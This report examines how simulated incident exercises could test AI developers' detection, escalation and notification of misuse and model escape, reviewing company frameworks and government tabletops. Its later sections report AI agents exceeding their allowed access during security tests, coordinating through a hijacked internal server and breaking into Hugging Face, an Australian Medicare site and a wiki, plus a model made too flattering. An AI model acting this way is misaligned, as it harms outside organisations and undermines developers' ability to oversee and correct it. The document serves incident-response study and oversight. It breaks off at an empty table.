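# Simulated incident exercises as a test of how AI developers detect and report misuse

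## What a simulated incident exercise tests

In a simulated incident exercise, an organisation's staff rehearse their response to an invented emergency. Emergency services and computer-security teams use such exercises routinely. At an AI developer, the emergency may be a case of misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause or prepare harm, or a model escape, in which an AI system acts on systems or networks that its developer did not authorise it to reach. The organisers watch whether staff notice the event, report it to someone with authority to act, and tell the people and authorities outside the company who need to know. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes current practice in responding to AI incidents as "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and suggests exercises as one of the remedies.

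Suppose that late on a Friday, an automated filter at an AI developer flags the account of a user who has talked to a chatbot over two days about hurting people at a particular school. The alert joins a couple of hundred others in a reviewer's queue. Four things have to go right before the police can act. The reviewer has to recognize that this alert is not one of the many false alarms, and pass it to someone who is allowed to decide whether to tell the police. That person has to decide to tell them, and the message has to reach an officer who can act on it.

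Closing the account is not one of the four. The company may be right to close it, and can do so within a minute, but that does not inform the police.

### From signal to notification

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early account of how an AI company might organise its response to an incident. They use "deployment correction" to mean any restriction that a developer places on a model already in use, from blocking one user to withdrawing the model. They propose a four-stage cycle taken from computer security (preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, follow-up), but they illustrate it with invented cases, which are not evidence that it works. The cycle is still a good guide to where a response can fail.

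Incident response starts with a signal that something may be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues list many possible sources: automated monitoring of what users type and what the model answers, repeated testing of the released model, user complaints, outside researchers, and the press. In one of their cases, the company learns from investigative journalists that people have been using its model in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company's security team then responds properly but late, because its own monitoring didn't flag the misuse.

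Triage is the sorting of alerts. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish true positives, which are real incidents, from false positives, which are mistakes, and benign positives, which accurately flag activity the company had approved (such as a penetration test, in which hired specialists attack the company's systems). Triage fails when a reviewer puts a real incident in either of the other two classes. Making the filter that precedes triage more sensitive catches more real incidents but also sends reviewers more alerts that aren't real incidents. Reviewers who see mostly such alerts stop looking closely, which security staff call alert fatigue.

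The next step is escalation, typically from an analyst to the head of the security operations centre (a team on duty around the clock) and then to the chief information security officer. In another of the 2023 cases, the trouble begins after one in the morning, and the team understands it by five, while the security chief and the chief executive are asleep. The team's leader consults the written plan, finds that the situation warrants a shutdown without further permission, and shuts the model down. Without that provision, the same capable team might have waited until morning for permission.

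Containment means stopping the harm from spreading. It can fail even when the earlier steps were quick, because disabling an account changes little if the user already has a dangerous design and has circulated it. Faster containment is also not always better. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed for a while to find out who it is and what they want. An evaluator who scored containment only on speed would penalize this as a delay.

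The decision to notify is perhaps the easiest step to overlook, because it can go wrong even when the technical work succeeds. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote an eight-criterion procedure for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and applied it to ten incidents. The result for a state-sponsored hacking campaign that Anthropic had detected and disrupted was "escalate". Another incident was the allegation that OpenAI's internal systems flagged a user's violent conversations, that the company did not alert the authorities, and that the user went on to carry out a school shooting. The result for this one was "discard". The researchers treated AI as a possible source of warning about the shooting, not as one of its causes. Because the procedure concerns coordination between countries, the result does not mean that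 the local police had no need to know. But it does show how a careful rule about AI incidents can exclude a case where the important fact is what the company knows, regardless of what its model did.

Gomez and colleagues also describe what they call detection asymmetry. For most types of AI incident, the early signs are visible almost only to the developer, which has the least incentive to report them. If a company wrongly decides to stay silent, outsiders may never learn that it made a decision. An exercise partly avoids this problem because the organisers planted the signal and know what there was to find and report.

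Finally, the exercise tests the notification itself, which can arrive late, go to the wrong office or leave out what the recipient needs. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set up communication channels with the relevant agencies beforehand, with different agencies for cyber and biological incidents. A company that has not done so may make the right decision but lose hours finding out how to reach the agency.

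### Sharing, reporting and responding

People commonly call several of these steps "incident reporting". In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, tried to separate them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The paper defines information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. It runs in all directions, needs no triggering event and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated public authority that a qualifying event has happened, usually required by a law or an agreement. Incident response is the real-time work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering.

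The distinction between sharing information and reporting matters in an exercise. An employee who tells colleagues at other companies about a dangerous user has shared information but has not reported anything. The Frontier Model Forum stated in workshop slides that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. It also warns against assuming that a duty to report produces people who can act. That warning applies as much to the authority receiving a report as to the company sending it.

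Incident response, as the Forum defines it, begins once someone has identified an incident, and a report also presupposes that someone has. Before either can happen, someone has to notice the signs of an incident and distinguish them from irrelevant activity. An exercise that began where the Forum's definition of response begins would therefore not test whether the reviewer can find an incident in her queue.

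Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are harder to classify. The Forum holds that voluntary sharing generally suits them better than formal reporting, because broad reporting duties would make serious cases harder to notice and companies wary of sharing anything. This worry is reasonable, though the Forum's own members would be subject to those duties. Gomez and colleagues lean toward formal reporting. They give near misses a separate criterion and point to aviation, where international rules require near misses to be investigated on a no-blame principle. They found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses. An exercise scenario that ends in a near miss therefore has no agreed right answer at the notification step. The designer has to decide beforehand what staff should do, or use the scenario only to observe how they respond.

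### Where the alarm goes off

Different people tend to be the first to notice misuse and model escapes. Misuse shows up in customer traffic, so the staff who review flagged accounts usually see it first. A model escape shows up mainly in the company's own research and test systems, where the first person able to notice it may be an engineer checking on a training run. Looking for incidents is not that engineer's job, and she may not know whom to call.

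Triage also differs between an escape and misuse, because an AI system under test regularly does strange things, often at the researchers' request. An alert from such a system looks like a benign positive, meaning approved activity that triggered an alert, and usually is one. Responders have to distinguish a real escape from these alerts. To contain an escape, the company also has to stop its own work, rather than close a customer's account as it would for misuse.

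*Deployment corrections* is less helpful for incidents involving a model still in training or internal testing, because O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to models that a company offers through an interface it controls. Likewise, a company that has rehearsed only for customer misuse has learned little about whether its research staff would report a problem.

### The organisation as the thing tested

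A simulated incident exercise tests how an AI company's staff respond to an incident, whereas the model evaluations and safeguard red-teams that companies already run test the technology. In a model evaluation, researchers might measure whether the model can help someone break into a power company's network. In a safeguard red-team, people acting as adversaries try to get that help from the model despite the company's filters. The organisers of an incident exercise assume that something has already happened and watch what the staff do over the following hours.

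*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an early-warning system with exercises that would measure, among other things, the time to triage, how long a compromise lasts and the quality of disclosure. None of these is a property of a model. Gomez and colleagues considered using detection latency, the delay before anyone notices an incident, as a criterion, but dropped it because they considered it a property of the monitoring infrastructure, not the incident. That seems right for their purpose, but an exercise should record detection latency because it reflects the monitoring infrastructure.

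Good results in one kind of test do not carry over to the others. A company can have a well-behaved model and strong filters but nobody on duty at the weekend, or an excellent night shift but a dangerous model. A written plan is weaker evidence than a test result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits NVIDIA with defined escalation procedures based on passages in its published framework, one of which mentions regular safety drills. The drills are needed to test whether the procedures work.

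### Kinds of exercise

The standard vocabulary comes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) divides exercises into discussion-based exercises, where people talk, and operations-based exercises, where people act in real time. The programme is still current. The Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (June 2026) invited public comment on its documentation.

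The best-known discussion-based form is the tabletop exercise. A facilitator presents a scenario and the participants say what they would do, without touching a live system. FEMA advises facilitators to remind participants that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". A tabletop is cheap and shows quite a lot about what participants know and how they make decisions. It can reveal that two managers each expect the other to call the police, or that the lawyers and the security team disagree about what counts as a reportable event. But the facilitator starts by announcing an alert, so participants can only guess whether the company's monitoring would have raised it and whether a tired reviewer would have opened it.

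In a functional exercise, staff carry out their real tasks, with real tools and in real time, in response to simulated events. The organisers feed in pieces of information, called injects, at set times, such as an alert or a call from a journalist. Evaluators can then time the response and see whether the telephone list is up to date. But if the first inject is a ready-made alert, the exercise, like a tabletop, doesn't test whether the company would have detected the signal itself. To test monitoring, the organisers have to place simulated activity where the monitoring will look for it. Also, in FEMA's scheme, controllers in a simulation cell play any agency that is not taking part. Staff who notify "the police" may be talking to a colleague, so the evaluators learn that the company can send a warning but not whether the real police would receive it.

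"Unannounced" and "covert" describe how much the responders know about an exercise. They are not among FEMA's seven exercise types, which run from seminars to full-scale exercises with several agencies. In an unannounced exercise, the responders do not know the date or content in advance, so nobody can reread the plan the evening before or put the best analyst on shift. This gives the organisers a fairer picture of an ordinary day. However, staff may well realise partway through that it is an exercise, and people who know this can be more willing to wake the chief executive than they would be if they thought the incident was real.

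A covert test takes place on live systems, and the responders do not know that the event is simulated. *Covert Testing*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, specifies that the IT staff are unaware of the test while upper management knows and has given permission. Of all the kinds of exercise, this comes closest to showing what people would really do, including whether they would believe the alert. It is also the kind that can do damage, because staff who think an attack is real may cut off real customers or call the police. A small control team therefore has to supervise the test and be able to stop it. Unless someone at the receiving authority knows about the test, the team will probably have to step in just before staff send a message outside the company. Observers can then see whether staff decide to notify the authority, but often cannot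 see the notification itself.

### Practice and test

Any of these formats can serve for practice, and some can serve as a test, but the two aims conflict. In *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) distinguish tests from exercises by what each examines. A test measures whether a system works, using quantified metrics in conditions as close as possible to real operation, while an exercise is a simulated emergency that staff use to check a plan. They acknowledge that many people use the words interchangeably. Their own example of a test is whether a call tree, in which each person telephones the next few on a list, finishes within a time limit. The example fits their definition a little awkwardly, since a call tree consists of people, but it is a test because someone set the limit beforehand and anyone with a watch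 can check whether the staff met it.

Organisers of practice sessions want people to learn, so they help participants who are stuck. FEMA's planning guidance provides for this with contingency injects, extra pieces of information that a controller can release to prompt participants into action. Suppose the staff at an AI company overlook the simulated account for three hours. The controller may then have someone posing as a journalist call and ask about it, so that the participants' time isn't wasted. This is sensible, but after the call the exercise can no longer show whether the company would have found the account unaided. The evaluator therefore has to record the miss, and the time, before the call is made.

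## Exercises held so far by AI companies and governments

Each company decides whether to disclose that it missed an incident in an exercise, and no AI developer appears to have published the results of such an exercise. The public material consists of a few written commitments, some answers to a questionnaire, and accounts of exercises organised by government agencies and research institutes. Most of it covers what people decide once they know about an incident, with much less on how they would find out.

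### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company will handle models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI called for safety drills and recommended at least one a year. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions drills only in an appendix, in a list of changes. OpenAI says there that it will "deprioritize" them because it is moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they work.

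OpenAI deprioritised drills rather than abolishing them, and may well have held some since. But it no longer has a yearly minimum that outsiders can hold it to.

The change seems reasonable because a yearly drill samples one scenario on one day, and an AI company's models, filters and staff may all be different six months later. Red-teamers who plant disguised requests every week would find out much sooner that a new filter had stopped working. OpenAI gives some examples of what it has in mind in an appendix on safeguards, though only as illustrations. The company could red-team each of its automated and human review mechanisms to check whether it would catch malicious users, and measure their precision (the share of alerts that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that raise an alert). It could set its human monitoring teams a time limit for detecting and acting on abuse, and measure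 how often they met it. For models that act against instructions, it could study whether people with the right expertise understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs.

Continuous red-teaming would probably test detection and triage better than a yearly drill, but it would not test much else. The same appendix lists wider channels to law enforcement among the possible safeguards, yet none of the checks it suggests would show whether a message reaches the police. If a red-teamer had planted the Friday-night alert about a school, OpenAI could learn whether the reviewer opened it, but not whether her superiors would then have called the police. This supports using continuous red-teaming alongside drills, unless drills take so much staff time that a company has to choose, which OpenAI does not claim.

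Escalation in particular would benefit from rehearsal. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, normally reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework also has a fast track for risks that develop rapidly, in which the group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates any immediate reaction with the leadership. OpenAI gives no times for these steps, but a drill could show how long the fast track takes at night while the chair is travelling.

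### A plan without a published exercise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes the company's procedures more fully. OpenAI wrote it to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the AI Safety Incident Response Plan it describes, OpenAI may learn of a potential incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off its platform. Staff then decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams to inform. Response teams investigate the cause and contain the damage, and OpenAI determines whether it must report the incident to an authority. Afterwards it may hold a retrospective if it thinks one is needed.

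OpenAI mentions no exercise of this plan, though the plan itself may provide for some. The published description suggests what they could usefully test. For example, OpenAI keeps a separate response plan for cybersecurity incidents, and an AI system that broke into another company's network would seem to fall under both plans. Even a short tabletop exercise would show whether the two teams agree on who would be in charge.

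The timing of the external report is another example. OpenAI intends to base a report on the investigation and remediation of the incident, and to file it by the required deadline. But the deadline can arrive before the investigation has established much. Staff then have to send an authority a report that is mostly unknowns, which both engineers and lawyers may be reluctant to do. A timed exercise would show whether they send the report by the deadline or wait for more information.

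OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every twelve months to account for new laws, new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. This is worth doing, but reviewing a document would not reveal, for example, an outdated telephone number in the plan.

### Anthropic's promise of exercises

Anthropic made a more specific commitment in version 2.2 of its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It said it would develop internal procedures for incident scenarios and run exercises to make sure it was ready for them. One example was a pause in training after a model reaches a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the policy requires stronger protections. Another was a security incident involving a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The third was a severe jailbreak (a way of getting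 a released model past its safeguards) or similar weakness, which might force the company to restrict access to the model.

Rehearsing a pause in training is unusual, and it may be the most valuable of these exercises. Training runs are expensive, and the company would have to stop one against its own commercial interest, possibly without any outsider demanding it. Anthropic seems to have recognized this difficulty, since it also committed to "set expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses". Practicing a pause would also help the company respond to a model escape, when it would likewise have to shut down its own work.

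All of these scenarios, however, begin after Anthropic has learned that something has happened. The list does not include model escape, which became a practical problem in 2026, unless the scenario about weights is read very broadly. It also has no scenario that ends with a call to the police about a dangerous user. The commitment did not specify how often the exercises would be held or in what format, and it did not promise to publish the results. One hour-long discussion of each scenario among a few managers would arguably have satisfied it.

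Some of Anthropic's security plans come closer to testing detection. Anthropic (2026) still lists plans from October 2024 on its policy page, which it describes as non-binding. They include hiring outside specialists to simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders. The stated aim is to find vulnerabilities, but a simulated intrusion can also show whether the security team notices the intruder. Under the plans for jailbreaks, an automated classifier or an outside researcher finds the jailbreak, and staff start work on a patch. If they cannot patch it at once, they adjust the model's instructions in the meantime, and they pass cases that need judgement to human reviewers. This would make a good functional exercise, because an evaluator could time each step. But the exercise would end when the model was safe again, and the user who found the jailbreak might already have what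 he wanted.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, the promise of exercises no longer appears among the governance commitments. The eight commitments include a responsible officer, a channel for staff to report breaches of the policy and an outside review, but none concerns readiness for incidents. The changelog entry for the rewrite refers readers elsewhere for the reasons and does not mention exercises.

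Anthropic may still hold these exercises. The company now divides its commitments among several documents. Shortly before California's law took effect in January 2026, it announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it responds to safety incidents, among other things. The exercises may now be covered there, or in internal procedures that outsiders can't see.

Even so, the removal affects what an outsider can check. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the policy, this review covers procedure, not substantive outcomes. Under the 2025 version, a reviewer could have asked for proof that the exercises had taken place, but could hardly have asked whether the staff had done well. Without the commitment, a reviewer has no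 reason to ask for that proof.

Anthropic could publish the results of an exercise in its Risk Reports, which describe its safeguards and discuss how effective they are. It issues these every three to six months under its 2026 policy. It has also been willing to publish small failures, as in October 2024, when it disclosed that it had completed a round of model evaluations three days late. It would be more embarrassing to disclose that, for example, the night shift took five hours to find a planted account. A better reason for reticence is that information about what the monitoring missed is useful to anyone planning to misuse the model, which is a reason to fix the fault before publishing and to leave out some details. Anthropic already allows itself to redact its Risk Reports where publication could help someone cause harm.

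### What other companies report

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies about emergency response in a survey and summarised their answers in an assessment of how they report serious incidents (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said that in the previous twelve months it had conducted at least one full live emergency drill or simulation, and had successfully tested rolling a model back to an earlier version and restricting what a model can do. It also claimed to have a written emergency plan with a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster, and a 24-hour communication protocol with contacts at the relevant government agencies.

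Z.ai's drill is the only one that any company claims in the Institute's summary. The claim is hard to assess because it is self-reported and includes no date, scenario or result. "Full live" suggests a functional exercise rather than just a discussion. But the term might also cover a drill in which a manager announced an imaginary emergency and told engineers to roll back a model, which would show only that the company can contain an incident after someone has given the order.

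OpenAI's answer, which the Future of Life Institute printed in abridged form, covers response plans, escalation thresholds, designated response leads and on-call rotations. The printed part mentions no drill, but it describes a real case in which OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it made the model too flattering. This is better evidence than a drill that the company can roll back a model, since the model had real users. But it is poor evidence about detection, because anyone who used the model could notice the flattery, while hardly anyone outside the company could notice a user planning a crime in a private conversation.

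The Institute's entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contain nothing about drills. Since the Institute mainly assessed reporting, this is only weak evidence that those companies held none. Google DeepMind's closest commitment was to "aim to share relevant information" with governments if it assessed that a model had reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Such an assessment would proceed more slowly than an incident.

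The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest. Its six domains include risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability, but none is devoted to emergency response, so a company's grade is little evidence of how its staff would handle an incident.

AI companies appear to have become more interested in such exercises. Axios reported in October 2026 that they were gaming out a catastrophic event. Some of that planning concerns politics, including how governments would react. It may help companies avoid bad decisions, but it does not test whether they can detect misuse.

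### Tabletops with governments

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the part of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that works with private companies, organised the agency's first tabletop exercise on AI in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported participants as saying that a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system would require a different playbook from a typical hack. This seems plausible. For instance, if intruders have tampered with a model, its operators may struggle to work out which of its past answers they can trust. CISA held a second tabletop exercise in San Francisco in September 2024, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents.

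Companies follow the playbook voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as supporting information sharing without creating a duty to report. That may be the right approach for attacks on AI systems, because a company under attack usually has something to gain by asking the government for help. But when a company's own model has escaped, or a customer has used the model to hurt someone, contacting the government may lead to an investigation of the company. A company that shared information readily in Reston might be slower to do so in those cases.

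A scheduled meeting also removes some of the ordinary obstacles. The companies' staff were in a room with the officials they would otherwise have had to find, so nobody had to convince an unknown duty officer that the call was genuine. This makes the exercise much too easy as a test of notification, though it helps as practice, since people who have met are more likely to call each other later.

RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND, ran three exercises with officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France to examine how governments would cope with an AI incident, and reported on them in July 2026. Each exercise had two rounds, in which participants learned how the situation stood and decided what to do. The officials depended on what the developer chose to tell them. They also had no agreed thresholds for passing the matter to someone more senior.

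The officials' dependence on the developer fits the detection asymmetry that Gomez and colleagues describe. It is also partly a product of the format, because the scenario's writer decides how much the fictional developer discloses, and officials would have looked less helpless if it had disclosed more. The lack of thresholds is harder to attribute to the script, because the exercise only reveals whether a ministry has already decided when an AI incident goes to the minister.

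The missing thresholds also matter for exercises inside companies. Even if a company's staff did everything right and promptly sent a complete notice, the officials who received it might not know whether to act. An exercise in which a colleague plays the government would probably hide this problem, because the colleague knows the exercise is supposed to continue and will respond in a way that lets it.

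RAND has also held a series of exercises about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's account of the exercises, takes its insights from a scenario called the "Robot Insurgency". RAND calls these "Day After" exercises, which suggests that they can show little about detection, since by the day after, the players know that something has happened. But RAND did publish an after-action report, the written record of what an exercise showed and what needs fixing, and AI companies could do the same for their own exercises.

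### Where one test stops and the next begins

The tabletop exercises with officials covered the later part of a response, when people share information and decide how to act on it. RAND Europe's exercises reached the furthest stage, where officials have to act on a company's information. Companies' own tests cover some of the earlier part. Red-teaming of the kind OpenAI describes can test whether monitoring raises an alert and whether a reviewer recognises it. Z.ai's reported rollback tests and OpenAI's real rollback concern containment.

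These exercises could all go well and still miss a failure in how staff pass on warnings. Suppose a reviewer on Friday night recognises an alert about a school. She is unsure of herself and words her note to her manager so cautiously that he leaves it until Monday. This would count as a success in a red-team exercise, because the reviewer caught the planted case. It would not arise in a tabletop exercise, because the facilitator tells everyone plainly what has happened. To find this failure, the organisers would have to plant the signal, say nothing, and follow it until it either reached the person who calls the police or stopped being passed on. Neither the companies' published documents nor the accounts of the government exercises describe such a test.

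## Model escape: the Hugging Face breach and the incidents around it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. (An agent is a model that can use tools and work through a task without a person directing each step.) The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and they attacked Hugging Face to look for something that would help them pass. The episode wasn't planned as a test of OpenAI's staff, but it left a record, with dates, of what they noticed and what they did about it. No AI developer appears to have published as much about an exercise.

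Most of that record comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but the company's own investigation was outside their scope, and they did not check the claims in its report. The account of what staff saw and decided is therefore OpenAI's own. It contains several unflattering admissions, which is some reason to believe it.

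### Three warnings before the breach

Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test. The agents had turned an internal server into a message board and were using it to reach other parts of the network. The staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

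The monitoring had worked, someone had opened the alert, and the investigation had found roughly the right explanation. The mistake was in deciding how to respond. OpenAI gives no reasons for the advice, but one possible reason is that a test of hacking skill should produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert resembled a benign positive. OpenAI had approved the test, but not the agents' methods.

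The third warning came after the server stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline within hours and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 6 July they told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

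The responders had repaired a server, but the larger problem was what the agents were doing. An evaluator who scored only containment might still have rated the response well. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not at that time know about the message board or see why it mattered. The staff on call had known about it for eight days. Either nobody told the leaders, or somebody told them in a way that gave them no reason to worry.

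Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. But three alerts stand out more in a timeline than they would have at the time, and OpenAI does not say how many others its staff were handling in those weeks. In a simulated exercise, the organisers could count the other alerts that staff were handling.

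### From the attack to the public statement

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of a timeline the company published later.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to separate real signals from daily noise. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, that it did not know which model the agents used, and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It had also improved its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend had delayed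 its response.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Sending that message was sensible and routine. But Hugging Face had just described a swarm of short-lived agents, apparently built on a security research tool, operating over a weekend. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a security test that week, and some of them had already taken over one of OpenAI's own servers. Someone who knew all of this might have wondered whether the agents Hugging Face described were OpenAI's. Probably nobody knew all of it, because the people who check on suppliers seldom run model tests.

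OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach because its agents were, by 19 July, attacking OpenAI as well. At 12:03 UTC that day, the company's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems, and by 17:37 responders had begun to stop the ExploitGym runs. The response was quick, as it had been on 5 July, but the activity that set off the alert was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

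On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had left on an outside service, and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to what turned out to be the same incident, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that this was five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police. During those five days, law enforcement had a report of an attack by an unknown party, and OpenAI did not realise that the attack had come from its own models.

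### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of its agents' written reasoning to training runs and tests, and aims to notify staff within thirty minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page a responder at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within another thirty minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

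The rule about pausing is probably the most useful of these changes because it reverses the default. On 27 June the staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue, but they might well have thought they had one, because they had traced the alert to an approved test in their first investigation. A responder in the same position today could call that a false alarm. The rule works only if responders understand that an alert can come from an approved test and still be real.

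OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though a kind of behaviour is easier to recognise after studying a famous example of it. OpenAI's claim also doesn't cover what the person who received the page would have done. The plan of action in its report includes automated tests of the technical controls, but no exercise for the staff who respond to the alerts.

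OpenAI also acknowledges that such behaviour does not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is adding a protocol for misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what people intended) to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate and who may pause an activity or notify the people affected. In principle, this should settle some of the questions about overlapping response plans.

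### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed old training and test runs and found that an internal agent had also broken into an Australian government website. The agent, which OpenAI had asked to research medical spending, retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a site that publishes figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the information "not particularly sensitive". The government was angrier about how long it took to learn of the breach.

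The best account of the dates is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost a hundred pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent got in between four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian eastern time, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from 18 June to that email, but with Australian dates at both ends it was 83. (Some early reports, including WVIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), put the breach a month later, on 18 July.)

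OpenAI had sent the email to an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and the minister responsible said it also attracts hoaxes. They saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed on 15 September, after several days of checking, that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Officials were still not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. The prime minister announced the breach two days later.

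Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, and had since learned to "inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. This is a clear example of the detection asymmetry that Gomez and colleagues describe.

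Kwon's explanation is believable, but the officials still had to ask what had happened, even though OpenAI had spent a month establishing the facts. The explanation also doesn't account for the choice of address. OpenAI's security team may have followed a routine it knew well. When security researchers find a flaw in someone else's website, they write to the published address, describe the flaw and offer to help. OpenAI's email was likewise about a "security vulnerability", although it also described what the model had done on the server. The routine suits a stranger who has found a flaw, but here OpenAI's own agent had used the flaw. An agency sorting through tips would treat the two kinds of report very differently if it recognised which one it had received.

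OpenAI has promised to do better, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) lists immediate notification and regular updates among the company's new measures, along with a review of its agents' tests back to November 2025. The review involves searching about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than half a million US dollars a day. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than a hundred organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents.

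### Other disclosures, and the lags compared

Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective brought another case to light on 4 September, when they reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had seen about twenty edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company did not immediately explain what it had known or why it had waited until the press reported the story. Hugging Face has a security team that works through the night when necessary, but a nearly abandoned wiki may have nobody who would notice an intruder.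 A developer therefore cannot count on its victims to report an intrusion.

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's agents, have broken into other organisations' systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but the value of that statement depends on how thoroughly the company has looked.

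In the table, the detection lag is the time from the start of the activity until the developer recognised the incident. The notification lag is the time from then until the developer told an affected party outside the company.

| Incident | Activity began | Developer recognised it | Developer told those affected | Public learned of it | Detection lag | Notification lag |
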